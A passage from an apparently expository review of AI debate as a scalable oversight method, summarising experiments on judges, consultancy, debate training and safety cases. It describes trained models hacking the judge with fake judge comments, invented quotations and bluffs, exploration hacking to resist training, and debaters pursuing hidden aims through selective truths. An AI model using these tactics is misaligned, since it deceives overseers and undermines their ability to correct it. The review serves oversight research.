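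The other common comparison is with consultancy, where a single adviser defends the true answer in half the sessions and a false one in the rest. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, consider this a weak baseline because a judge who hears both sides should do better than one who, in half the sessions, hears only the wrong side.

They propose a measure called the agent score difference. Let *t* be the probability that the judge gives to the true answer after hearing an agent defend it, and *f* the probability that the judge gives to the false answer after hearing an agent defend that one. Then:

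agent score difference = log *t* − log *f*

If *t* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29, so the agent gets a higher reward for defending the truth. In consultancy, *t* and *f* come from separate sessions and don't have to add up to 1. A persuasive consultant might reach 0.9 with either answer and gain nothing from honesty. In a debate where two copies of one model speak simultaneously, the judge reads the same transcript whichever copy is being scored, so *f* is 1 − *t*. The measure then gives the same information as the judge's confidence in the truth.

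The difference matters when models are honest for other reasons. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a judge who believes whatever an AI system chooses to say. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose which answer to argue for, it chose the correct one for over 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems, so this judge would be over 90% accurate. But the system would do equally well by lying, because the judge believes it either way: *t* and *f* are both 1, and the score difference is 0.

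They tried the measure on 100 such problems, with GPT-4o-mini as judge and stronger models, some of which had a calculator, as agents. They used a version that runs from −2 to 2:

| Method | Average score difference |
|---|---|
| Judge alone (the agent is scored on agreeing with the judge) | 1.24 |
| Judge reads one argument | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, in which the judge can ask questions | 0.28 to 0.37 |
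| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |

These scores mean that the judge gave the true answer an average probability of about 85% after simultaneous debate, compared with 81% when it worked alone. Debate therefore looks far better than consultancy but only slightly better than no help. Consultancy did worse than a single argument. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues attribute this to the questions put to the consultant, because each reply gave it another chance to mislead this judge.

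### Hiding a text from the judge

To test debate as a way of supervising superhuman systems, experimenters need questions that they know the answers to but the judge can't answer alone. They usually let the debaters read a text that the judge can't see. The questions come from QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension questions, many about old science-fiction stories. The difference in information stands in for a difference in ability, since the judge may be as clever as the debaters.

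In early experiments in 2022, Parrish and colleagues tried debates of one and two turns on QuALITY. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that these debates, in which judges did not have full access to the text, did not make the judges more accurate.

The first success came in 2023 with human debaters. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* recruited 19 people, including 12 members of New York University's debating team, who took turns as debaters and judges. In each round, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story. Software marked genuine quotes so that the judge could trust them. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, with a small penalty for each extra round.

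Each debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the final probability that the judge gave to its answer. Raising one debater's score always lowered the other's, but the scoring was not zero-sum. The two scores added up to −2 when the judge gave each answer 50%, which was the highest possible total, and to about −3.5 when the judge gave one answer 90%.

Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the team introduced consultancy four months into collecting the data. When GPT-4 replaced the debaters, debate was no better than consultancy. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving, or that they had not found the right instructions for it.

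In 2024, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reported success with AI debaters. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo argued for three rounds, speaking simultaneously. For each speech, the model produced 16 versions, and a second model that couldn't see the story picked the one likeliest to persuade. The table compares the main results from both experiments:

| Debaters | Judges | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
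|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | Near 50% | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

In the first row, "near 50%" is the belief most judges reported before the debate. Honesty gave debaters an advantage of about 290 Elo points in the first row, 350 in the second and 200 in the third. These advantages are large enough that a dishonest debater would need to be considerably more skilled to overcome them.

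### Why quotes favour the truth

Some of this advantage comes from the quoting system. The experimenters chose questions on which careful readers agreed, so the story contains evidence for the true answer. The honest debater can show that evidence to the judge. The dishonest debater can quote passages out of context but cannot invent them. This resembles Irving and colleagues' digit experiment, where debaters chose which pixels to reveal but could not alter them.

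The 2024 researchers tested how much the quotes mattered, using GPT-4-Turbo as both debater and judge. The judge was less accurate when debaters could argue but not quote, because a liar could more easily make things up. The judge was most accurate when debaters could only quote, so adding arguments to the quotes helped the liar. The researchers kept the arguments anyway because real debates would have them.

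*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs* acknowledges that without verified quotes, a debater with the false answer could make up a different story in which that answer is right, and a judge who had never seen the original could not tell. The result is therefore closer to Milgrom and Roberts's model, in which interested parties can withhold evidence but not fabricate it, than to a debate in which either side may claim anything.

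The design also makes rebuttals easy to find and follow. The evidence against a lie is in a story of about 7,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which both debaters can read in full. A judge who could read the story would rarely need help, since GPT-4-Turbo answered 92.5% of the questions correctly when given the text. If a debater's advantage were instead that it could reason in ways the judge could not, showing the judge a passage might not be enough to refute a lie.

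### What happens as debaters become more persuasive

The 2024 experiment tested whether a small honest advantage would shrink as AI systems improved, which would be worrying. It ran a tournament of 20 debaters made from four language models. The researchers varied persuasiveness by changing how many versions of a speech each debater could choose from, or by letting it revise after criticism. They gave each debater one Elo rating for defending true answers and another for defending false ones. The gap between the two ratings measures how much easier it is for that debater to win when defending the truth.

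The gap was larger for debaters that were more persuasive overall. When the researchers then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on new questions, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts. In consultancy, by contrast, choosing the most persuasive speech helped dishonest consultants more than honest ones, so accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive.

The 2023 experiment fits this pattern, since replacing GPT-4 with skilled people made debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. The causes of the judges' mistakes fit it too. In 46% of the debates that the judge got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence that a better debater would have found. In 52% of the consultancies that the judge got wrong, the consultant had kept the relevant evidence obscure, which a better consultant would do more often.

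This result is the best experimental support for the idea that debate gets safer as debaters improve, but it also depends on quoting. Stronger debaters in the tournament used more genuine quotes, longer ones, and fewer invented ones. So some of what the researchers measured as persuasiveness was skill at finding evidence, which helps the debater who has more evidence to find. Debaters who became more persuasive in other ways, such as by flattering the judge, might not show the same growing gap.

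### When the judge can see everything

If debate helped only by giving the judge quotes from a hidden text, it should help less when nothing is hidden from the judge. Kenton and colleagues found roughly this in 2024, when they extended the experiments to mathematics, programming, logic and questions with images. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate*, debate without a hidden text did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly, and it could reduce accuracy when the judge was either much weaker than the debaters or the same model. Elasky and colleagues also note that debate's advantage on QuALITY weakens once judges can read the passage.

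In the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, the judge saw the whole problem and the proposed solution. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The critic could agree with the solution, so nobody had to defend a falsehood. The baseline was also stronger than usual, because the consultant defended an answer it had produced and believed.

The table shows how much a critic changed the judge's score for telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the solution for themselves:

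| Debater and judge | Task | Change from consultancy to debate (percentage points) | Checked the solution: consultancy | Checked the solution: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
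| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

With simpler instructions for the judge, the third gain fell to 7.3 points but remained statistically significant. The changes in the last two rows could easily be due to chance.

Hidden information was therefore not necessary in the first three pairs, where the critic assessed solutions better than the judge did. In all five pairs, the critic was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that alone was not enough. A developer could measure a critic's advantage over the judge on problems with known answers before relying on debate, although Elasky and colleagues warn that their condition does not apply straightforwardly to debates with assigned sides.

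Where debate helped, it mainly reduced the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted, by 7.3 to 10 percentage points. The share of correct solutions they rejected hardly changed. This matters for training because rewarding a wrong solution teaches a model to repeat it. A second consultant didn't provide the same benefit on the programming problems, so the gain came from independent criticism, not just more computing power.

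### Do the replies matter?

Elasky and colleagues found that the critic's opening statement provided nearly all the benefit of debate. When they removed the later speeches, judges in the pairs that had benefited reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. The original argument for debate, by contrast, relies on replies that force a liar into further lies.

Other experiments also found no clear benefit from longer debates. On QuALITY, the best AI judge was no more accurate after six rounds than after one or two, and a weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, became much less accurate after the second round. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found no significant difference between two and four turns on mathematics problems.

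Human judges may benefit more from the later rounds. In a third of the mistaken verdicts in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the judge had ended the debate after a single round or right after changing their mind, so the debaters could not respond to the judge's final reasoning.

These results mean that the experiments mostly measure the value of hearing one good objection. They don't refute the theoretical case for long debates, because that case concerns questions too large for the judge to examine, while the questions here, about school mathematics and short stories, can be settled in a few sentences.

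### People who start with false beliefs

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) tests debate without a hidden text and with judges who may have to overcome their own beliefs. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological developments that many people know little about, such as quantum computers and pictures of black holes. For each development, they wrote ten pairs of statements, each with one true and one false. In one pair about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one is that it paid for research into them and then concluded they were not viable.

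Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, speaking simultaneously for three rounds of at most 100 words each. They also had to argue from a general position. In this example, the liar had to maintain that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers feared that without this rule, the two debaters might gradually come to argue for the same view in different words.

The research paper reports that, among 92 people who read a debate, the share choosing the true statement rose from 41.3% (38 people) beforehand to 57.6% (53 people) afterwards. Nineteen corrected a wrong answer and four abandoned a right one. Newspaper coverage, including that of the Argentine paper El Cronista, gives these percentages as the main result of a study of 507 people, but the other 415 took part in consultancy, group discussions or a test on related questions.

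The starting accuracy of 41.3% was worse than chance because the researchers deliberately included about as many people who held a false general belief as people who held the true one, and wrote each false statement to fit the false belief. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft don't exist will naturally prefer the story about abandoned research.

| General belief | People | Right before debate | Right after debate |
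|---|---|---|---|
| True | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| False | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| All | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |

The improvement is statistically significant for the whole group but not for either half alone. Most people with a false general belief still sided with the dishonest debater after the debate.

Chance may also have lowered the initial accuracy. In the two group-discussion conditions, people read the same kind of debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone. They had a similar mixture of beliefs, but 52.0% and 50.5% of their initial answers were right. Adding them to the 92 gives 324 people, who were right 48.5% of the time before the debate and 58.6% afterwards. Fifty-eight corrected a mistake and 25 made a new one. The gain is about ten points, compared with sixteen for the 92 alone, but it is based on more than three times as many people.

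The honest debater therefore won about 59% of the time, an advantage of around 60 Elo points. For the original 92 people alone, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 47% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected in an even contest. Debate clearly helped people correct themselves, but the honest debater had a much smaller advantage than in the QuALITY experiments, where the honest side could produce verified quotes.

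Consultancy, in which people questioned a single adviser, did not improve accuracy. Among the 80 people in this group, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57% to 73%. Final accuracy was nine points higher with debate than with consultancy, but in groups this small the difference could be due to chance.

Confidence was more informative after debate. Among people who were at least 75% confident after reading a debate, about 74% were right. The researchers also grouped judges of the same debate in threes and weighted their votes by confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion with other people or with AI models did not help.

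### AI judges who already know the answer

AI judges would decide most debates in training, so their results matter more for the original proposal. When the researchers gave them no special instructions about what to believe, most began with far more knowledge than the human judges:

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
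| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma are statistically significant. Debate did little to improve the larger models' judgments, but the honest debater still won 79% to 96% of debates before these five judges. Training a model on these verdicts would usually reward it for defending the truth. However, debate is meant to help judges who don't already know the answer, and honesty won here mainly because the judges did.

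Gemma, a small model far weaker than the debaters, is a more worrying case. It could answer most of the questions correctly before reading the debates, but after reading them it chose the honest debater slightly less than half the time. A judge may therefore be too weak to benefit from honest arguments but still able to follow dishonest ones. Li and colleagues' theory, like the other protocols, assumes that the judge is right about the final claims, and that assumption would fail with Gemma as the judge.

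The researchers also tried to give AI judges true or false beliefs by describing a character who held them and telling the judge to respond as that character. Half the judges were given the true belief and half the false one, so accuracy began near 50%. Debate raised it to 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 60.9% for GPT-4o, but made no significant difference for the other three large models. Claude Sonnet 4 judges with a false belief were right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it. This is weak evidence that the judges were stubborn, because they were told both to stay true to the character and to change their minds if given strong reasons. A judge that ignored the honest debater may have been staying in character.

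Increasing the number of AI judges on a panel from three to seven did not reliably improve final accuracy either, and forcing three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree lowered it from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of identical models, a lone judge with the right belief gave way more often than a lone judge with the wrong one. The researchers suggest this could count against the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the difference in three-judge panels was not statistically significant, it reversed when the panels contained different models, and the judges were sincerely following their assigned beliefs rather than trying to win a debate.

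### An assigned liar is not a liar trained to win

In all the experiments with assigned sides, researchers told the dishonest debater to lie, and it had little practice at lying. Language models trained to be helpful and honest are often reluctant to lie. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs*, debaters with the false answer often conceded, so the researchers chose the most plausible wrong answers and rewrote the instructions to keep the debaters arguing. Because of this reluctance, these experiments may make lying look harder than it is.

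The honest debaters were not at their best either. When the 2024 researchers read the debates that human judges got wrong, they found that the most common cause of these mistakes was a weak case from the honest side, usually because of poorly chosen quotes. Training would probably improve both debaters, but we can't tell from these experiments which would improve more.

Picking the most persuasive of 16 speeches is a mild form of optimisation that finds only arguments the model already produces fairly often. Suppose a model produces a particular deceptive trick once in 10,000 attempts. A set of 16 speeches would include the trick about 0.16% of the time, so the trick would hardly affect the results. But a model rewarded whenever the trick worked could learn to use it in every debate.

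A trained debater could also choose when to lie, but the experimenters assign a lie on every question and report an average. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, honest debaters lost about a quarter of the QuALITY debates. That average doesn't show whether the judge had a one-in-four chance of being wrong on every question or reliably chose the false answer to a quarter of them. In the second case, a trained debater could learn to recognise those questions and lie only on them.

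Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore suggest looking at the lowest score differences as well as the average. To do this, experimenters could repeat each debate many times with new speeches, which would separate questions on which the liar was lucky from those on which it nearly always wins. Even then, they would find only the weaknesses that their assigned liars happened to exploit.

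## Whether training produces honest debaters

Experiments with assigned liars measure how well a lie can do, but they don't show how a debater will behave after being trained only to win. Even if honesty is the best strategy, training may stop short of it or never converge.

### Close to the best play

Irving and colleagues could only hope that debaters who play nearly perfectly would also try to be honest. How reasonable that hope is depends on how much lying reduces a debater's chance of winning.

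Suppose a lie scores δ less on average than an honest answer, and training stops when neither debater could gain more than ε by changing its policy. A debater that lies on a fraction *f* of questions loses *f*δ on average, so *f* can be at most ε/δ. If ε is 0.02, the debater can lie on up to 5% of questions when δ is 0.4, and on all of them when δ is 0.02. In the protocols designed to deal with obfuscated arguments, δ can be even smaller.

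A debater loses the most reward on the kinds of lies that the judge often catches, so a debater that still lies late in training will mostly tell lies that the judge is bad at catching.

Irving and colleagues add that behaviour near the equilibrium depends heavily on the judge's instructions, especially on how the judge weighs a better argument against a flaw in the opponent's. A judge who cares mainly about flaws may encourage debaters to invent them.

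### Forgetting how to catch a liar

An invented example shows how training could fall into the cycle that Irving and colleagues describe, in which honest debaters forget how to expose lies. Suppose the judge sides with an honest Alice 80% of the time, and a lie wins unless Bob exposes it. Lying wins more often than honesty once Bob exposes fewer than 20% of lies. If he starts by exposing 60% and loses a tenth of his remaining skill in every thousand debates without a lie, he falls below 20% after 11,000 debates. Alice then starts lying and wins slightly more than before, until Bob relearns how to catch her. A developer who watched only her win rate would see it stay near 80% for a long time and might conclude that training had stabilized.

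One remedy is to train each debater against a pool of opponents from different stages of training. If the pool includes versions of Alice that lied, Bob keeps practising how to catch her lies. But this can't prepare him for a kind of lie that no earlier version told, and Irving and colleagues warn that pools are not guaranteed to work. Pools are not always necessary either. The first version of the Go-playing program AlphaGo trained against a pool, but later versions did not.

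Honest mistakes may help to prevent cycles. If Alice tries to solve hard problems and often fails, Bob still has errors to find, even when she never lies. This keeps him in practice at exposing lies only if that requires the same skill as finding mistakes. It may require a different skill, because a liar can choose where to hide a falsehood.

Irving and colleagues describe a related difficulty with drastic behaviour, such as an attempt to manipulate the judge. A developer would like debaters that never attempt it but would reliably expose an opponent that did. If the system is safe only because neither debater has ever tried, there may be nothing to correct a debater that suddenly starts.

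### The first training experiments

A 2023 attempt to train models to debate did not make judges significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first study to report that such training helped. It used two-answer questions about stories from QuALITY, which the judge had not read, and each debater had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this research, uses consultancy, in which a model argues without an opponent, to represent ordinary training on human ratings. Comparing debate with consultancy is therefore meant to show what an opponent adds.

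The hypothesis in the 2024 study was that better debaters would produce more accurate verdicts as long as their skill at refuting arguments kept pace with their skill at making them. The positive result fits that hypothesis but is poor evidence that training makes a debater honest, because a model that has to defend the false answer in half its debates gets as much practice arguing for falsehoods as for truths.

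To test whether debate rewards honest answers, researchers have to let the debater choose what to say. Two experiments in 2026 did this with mathematics problems. One model proposed and defended a solution, and a critic attacked it before a weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues ran one of the experiments and discuss the other, which trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on MATH, a standard collection of problems. Training made the solutions more accurate, but the critic also learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model could solve most of the problems before training. They think this is why the other team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, which left it room to improve.

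Solutions can improve even while the judging gets worse. Suppose the judge initially accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones, but accepts only 30% and 5% after the critic has learned tricks for getting solutions rejected. The judge now rejects most correct solutions. But a correct solution is six times as likely to win as a wrong one, so the proposer still gains from giving a correct solution.

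### Training with and without a critic

The experiment by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, published in August 2026, is the most informative test so far. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they never updated, as the judge. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, and the judge could solve about 66% of them on its own. The trained model started slightly below that level but soon overtook the judge, so a weaker model was supervising a stronger one for most of the training.

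Kenton and colleagues compared three kinds of training. In the baseline, Alice wrote a solution and the judge's votes determined her reward. In debate, the judge also read a reply from Bob, played by the same model. In the third kind, a program compared Alice's answer with the known answer, and the results show roughly how well the model could do with perfect supervision. The other two kinds used known answers only to measure accuracy.

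| Training | Runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| Checked answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Adding a critic produced a gain of only two percentage points, which closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on checked answers. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this figure is too high because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

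They consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued with a critic, whereas it peaked and then fell without one. On a task with no known answers, a developer can't see when accuracy peaks, so a method that stays accurate when training runs too long is more useful than one that has to be stopped at the right moment.

### Measuring how badly the judge is fooled

Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting errors in how the reward is decided. When those errors are the judge's, it amounts to judge hacking. Kenton and colleagues track it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely verdicts match the truth. Suppose the judge accepts *a* correct solutions and rejects *b*, and accepts *c* wrong solutions and rejects *d*. The coefficient is then:

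(*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*))

This measure is 1 if every verdict is right and around 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. An invented example shows why it is more informative than the share of correct verdicts. Alice writes 100 solutions, of which 75 are correct both before and after she learns to fool the judge.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions the judge accepts | 70 of 75 | 74 of 75 |
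| Wrong solutions the judge accepts | 15 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| Alice's win rate | 85% | 97% |
| Correct verdicts | 80% | 76% |
| Matthews coefficient | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Gain in win rate from being right | 33 points | 7 points |

The share of correct verdicts hardly changes, but Alice now gains very little by solving the problem. In the actual experiment, the coefficient fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

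### What the players learned to do

Without a critic, Alice learned to insert fake comments from the judge or from Bob, and about 90% of her solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. She also used authoritative language, relied on shortcuts and declared problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, often just repeating her steps.

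These tricks did not become dominant when Bob was there, although Alice still used shortcuts and occasionally blamed the problem. Bob learned to point out steps she had actually skipped or failed to justify, which the judge found convincing. He also learned to quibble over the problem's wording, which sometimes won him a vote or two but rarely a majority.

Bob's own behaviour is less encouraging. In most runs, he was instructed to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training he often did, but by the end he rarely conceded. Under another set of instructions, he was to present the strongest case against Alice. He ended up behaving the same way under both because the reward had overridden the instructions.

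This is expected, since Bob earns a reward only from votes against Alice. Once she solves about three-quarters of the problems, he can earn a reward in that share of his debates only by misleading the judge. Alice and Bob are the same model, so training that makes it more accurate as Alice may make it less honest as Bob. Users would see only its work as Alice, but Kenton and colleagues did not test whether habits learned in one role carry over to the other.

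### Keeping the critic in check

The critic, Bob, became a much bigger problem when Kenton and colleagues didn't restrict its replies. In early trials, the replies grew longer, their length swayed the judge, and Bob soon won on almost every problem, so Alice had little to gain by solving them. Kenton and colleagues think players will probably learn to hack the judge during debate training unless developers restrict them.

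They set a word limit on everything except Alice's solution, with a penalty that increased with the number of words over the limit. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all kept training stable, although at 150 Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. But a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain, so a limit low enough to prevent bluster could also prevent the rebuttals that debate relies on.

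Other changes to the training did not help. Showing the judge two solutions side by side, without a critic, led to faster hacking than the baseline. Making Alice write numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy and eventually led to worse hacking. In preliminary trials, allowing draws in debate gave results no better than the baseline.

Kenton and colleagues also checked for cycles. A stable win rate could mean that both players had stopped changing, or that both kept changing at the same pace. They therefore had each version of Alice play versions of Bob from slightly earlier and slightly later in training. Alice improved during roughly the first 40% of training and Bob during the first 25%. After that, neither consistently beat older opponents more often, and no clear cycle appeared. But the versions they compared were only 5% of the training run apart, so this test could miss a slow cycle.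 Alice also kept making honest mistakes, which may have given Bob continued practice.

### Honest rebuttal or a judge that is harder to fool

Debate is supposed to work because the critic finds the flaw in a lie and shows it to the judge. The experiment does not establish whether the benefit came mainly from this or from the judge reading more carefully because it expected objections. Expecting objections could have that effect whether or not the objections were any good.

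The skipped steps that Bob found are evidence of real rebuttal. The preliminary trials are further evidence, because critics that did not learn alongside Alice gave results similar to or worse than having no critic. If the judge only needed a reminder to read carefully, a fixed critic should have been enough. However, Kenton and colleagues cite another experiment that selected the best of several attempts instead of using training. A critic improved accuracy there, but optimising the critic as well as the proposer added little.

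Results with a weaker judge make honest rebuttal look less important. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its written assessments to fewer than fifty words, so it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. Bob then relied mostly on bluffs, making up quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claiming that she had misread the problem. Alice, when allowed to reply, also became more emphatic and accusatory. Yet verdicts were still more accurate with a critic than without one, and Alice's reply improved them further. With that reply, Alice's solutions were nearly as accurate as they had been under the normal judge with only a critic. This is good evidence that a further round can help a weak judge, even though the arguments were not honest.

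Kenton and colleagues even told Alice to give a wrong answer. At first she obeyed, and sometimes gave herself away with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". After training, she ignored the instruction and solved the problems as well as usual. When Bob was also told to mislead and the weaker judge was used, he invented errors throughout training and the judge often believed him, but Alice's accuracy still improved about as much.

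This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which the proposer gains by being right even though many verdicts are wrong. The test is also mild, because a model told to lie may stop lying more readily than one that has learned a different goal. Kenton and colleagues leave models of the second kind to future work.

Slower learning may explain part of the difference between debate and the baseline. In debate, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each training update, to a quarter of the usual rate to keep the two players stable. Only half of each batch of training data went toward improving Alice's solutions, so she may have had less chance to find tricks in the same number of steps. Slower learning could explain a delay in hacking better than it explains the higher peak.

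### Why accuracy stopped short

Kenton and colleagues don't know why accuracy under debate levelled off below the result for checked answers. They ruled out one explanation, that Bob could not tell right solutions from wrong ones, because he learned to classify them reasonably well when rewarded directly for doing so. He improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict.

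Bob knew which solutions were wrong and had good reason to say so, but still struggled to convince the judge. This casts doubt on the premise that the judge will recognise a flaw once someone points it out. The judge may have been too hard to sway, or its votes may have been too noisy for Bob to learn from.

The rules may also have made Bob's job harder. In the original game, exposing one flaw is enough to win. Here, the judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was correct. Even if Bob showed that a step was wrong, the answer could still be right by luck, so the judge might have to solve the problem to find out.

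When trained on only a fifth of the problems, the model trained on checked answers did much better on problems it had practised than on new ones. This gap in reward was smaller for the model trained on the judge's votes. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge may make the same exploitable errors on every question, while mathematical skills differ from problem to problem. A trick that works on a few training questions could then work on nearly all the others, which is another reason for caution.

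It is unknown how far these results apply outside mathematics. A judge can follow an argument about a calculation to a definite answer, but a debate about a policy or a research plan may not have one, which may make persuasive falsehoods harder to tell from sound reasoning. Guan and Hou also report a failure in training small models under prover-estimator rules, which shows that a game with good theoretical incentives doesn't guarantee good learning.

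### What a developer would have to show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute sketched one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. The system works in an offline data centre and sends back something like a research paper. The main danger is that it sabotages the company's research, for example by reporting false results. The developer would have to show that training has reached an equilibrium in which wrong answers are rare, that they stay rare while the system is in use, and that the company can tolerate them without disaster.

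The debate rules must make honesty the best strategy for debaters with realistic computing power. Buhl and colleagues had prover-estimator debate in mind, so they require that the estimator need only polynomially more computing power than the prover. A mathematical proof could show that suitable debaters exist, but the developer must also show that training can find them.

It is fairly easy to check that training has stopped improving the debaters. This shows at most that they have reached a local equilibrium, in which neither debater can do better by changing slightly. The safety case needs a global equilibrium, in which neither can do better by changing in any way. The tests with neighbouring versions by Kenton and colleagues are evidence of a local equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues note that a computer can quickly solve games of the relevant type that are small enough to write out as tables.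 They regard this as weak evidence, because a debate between neural networks is far too large to write out.

They rely on continued training to keep the error rate down once the system is in use. Let ρ be the largest loss one bad decision can cause and *k* the number of decisions between updates. With a perfect training objective, the total loss after *T* decisions, compared with an ideal system, grows no faster than *ρk*√*T*. A hundred times as many decisions would raise this limit tenfold, so the limit on the average loss per decision would fall to a tenth. This is reassuring only if ρ is small, because a low average doesn't protect against a single catastrophic decision.

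### Moves that a model never tries

Buhl and colleagues consider exploration hacking the main obstacle to reaching the right equilibrium. Training can reinforce only what a model does, so a model that avoids certain moves to prevent training from reinforcing them can keep its behaviour, even though those moves would earn a higher reward.

Training can fail to produce honest debaters if they never try an honest answer or a good criticism. Suppose Alice reports a false research result, and Bob could refute it but never does. The judge accepts the result, Alice is rewarded, and training doesn't push either of them to change. The game appears to have reached an equilibrium, even though Bob would gain by refuting the result. Opposed rewards were supposed to prevent this by giving him that incentive, but it has no effect on his training until he tries a refutation.

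Bob doesn't have to avoid the decisive criticism completely for it to be missing from training. If he makes it in one debate in a million, a training run of 100,000 such debates has only about a 10% chance of including it. In 2026 experiments by Brown, Kirch and colleagues, training removed deliberate underperformance more slowly when judges were weaker and, in a separate test, when debates were longer.

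The safety case therefore needs what Buhl and colleagues call an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the model isn't passing up much reward by leaving strategies untried. An advantage is that the developer doesn't have to define or detect a hidden plan, because the guarantee applies whatever the model's reason for not trying a strategy.

Nobody knows how to provide such a guarantee. One suggestion is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward doesn't fall, that is some evidence that she wasn't relying on criticisms he had failed to make. But if Bob has been avoiding those criticisms, he may keep avoiding them. Another suggestion is to take many samples from a different model that the developer trusts and see how much its best attempts improve on its usual ones. This gives a minimum for what the trained model should have discovered, though the minimum may be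 low if the trusted model is much weaker.

Buhl and colleagues also point out that exploration is useful only if the reward is right. Without the word limits in the August 2026 experiment, for example, a Bob who explored more thoroughly would presumably have found longer and more effective ways to sway the judge. A developer needs both a model that tries every good criticism and a judge that no bad criticism can fool. The judge's random errors should average out over training, but a debater can learn to exploit systematic ones.

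Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument along these lines. They offer the sketch mainly to identify what the argument still lacks.

### Honest play with a hidden aim

Even if training produced debaters that defend only true answers, they could still choose which truths to mention. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that checking a research paper for false claims might miss a paper whose claims are all true but subtly misleading. Holland and colleagues examine this freedom to choose among truths in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (September 2026).

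In their example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe, and the debater also wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage. Suppose the bridge has ten defects, each enough to prove it unsafe, and three of them suggest neglect. A debater with no hidden aim might cite one of those three 30% of the time, while one that wants to blame the maintenance company can cite one every time. It wins with true evidence for a true conclusion and also leads the judge to suspect the company.

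Holland and colleagues describe a debater with a hidden aim as maximising Φ + λΨ, where Φ measures success in the debate, Ψ measures success in the hidden aim, and λ is the weight the debater gives to that aim. Training on verdicts rewards only Φ. If many arguments win equally often, they earn the same reward, so the debater can choose the one with the highest Ψ. Training may then leave the hidden aim in place even if it removes every false answer.

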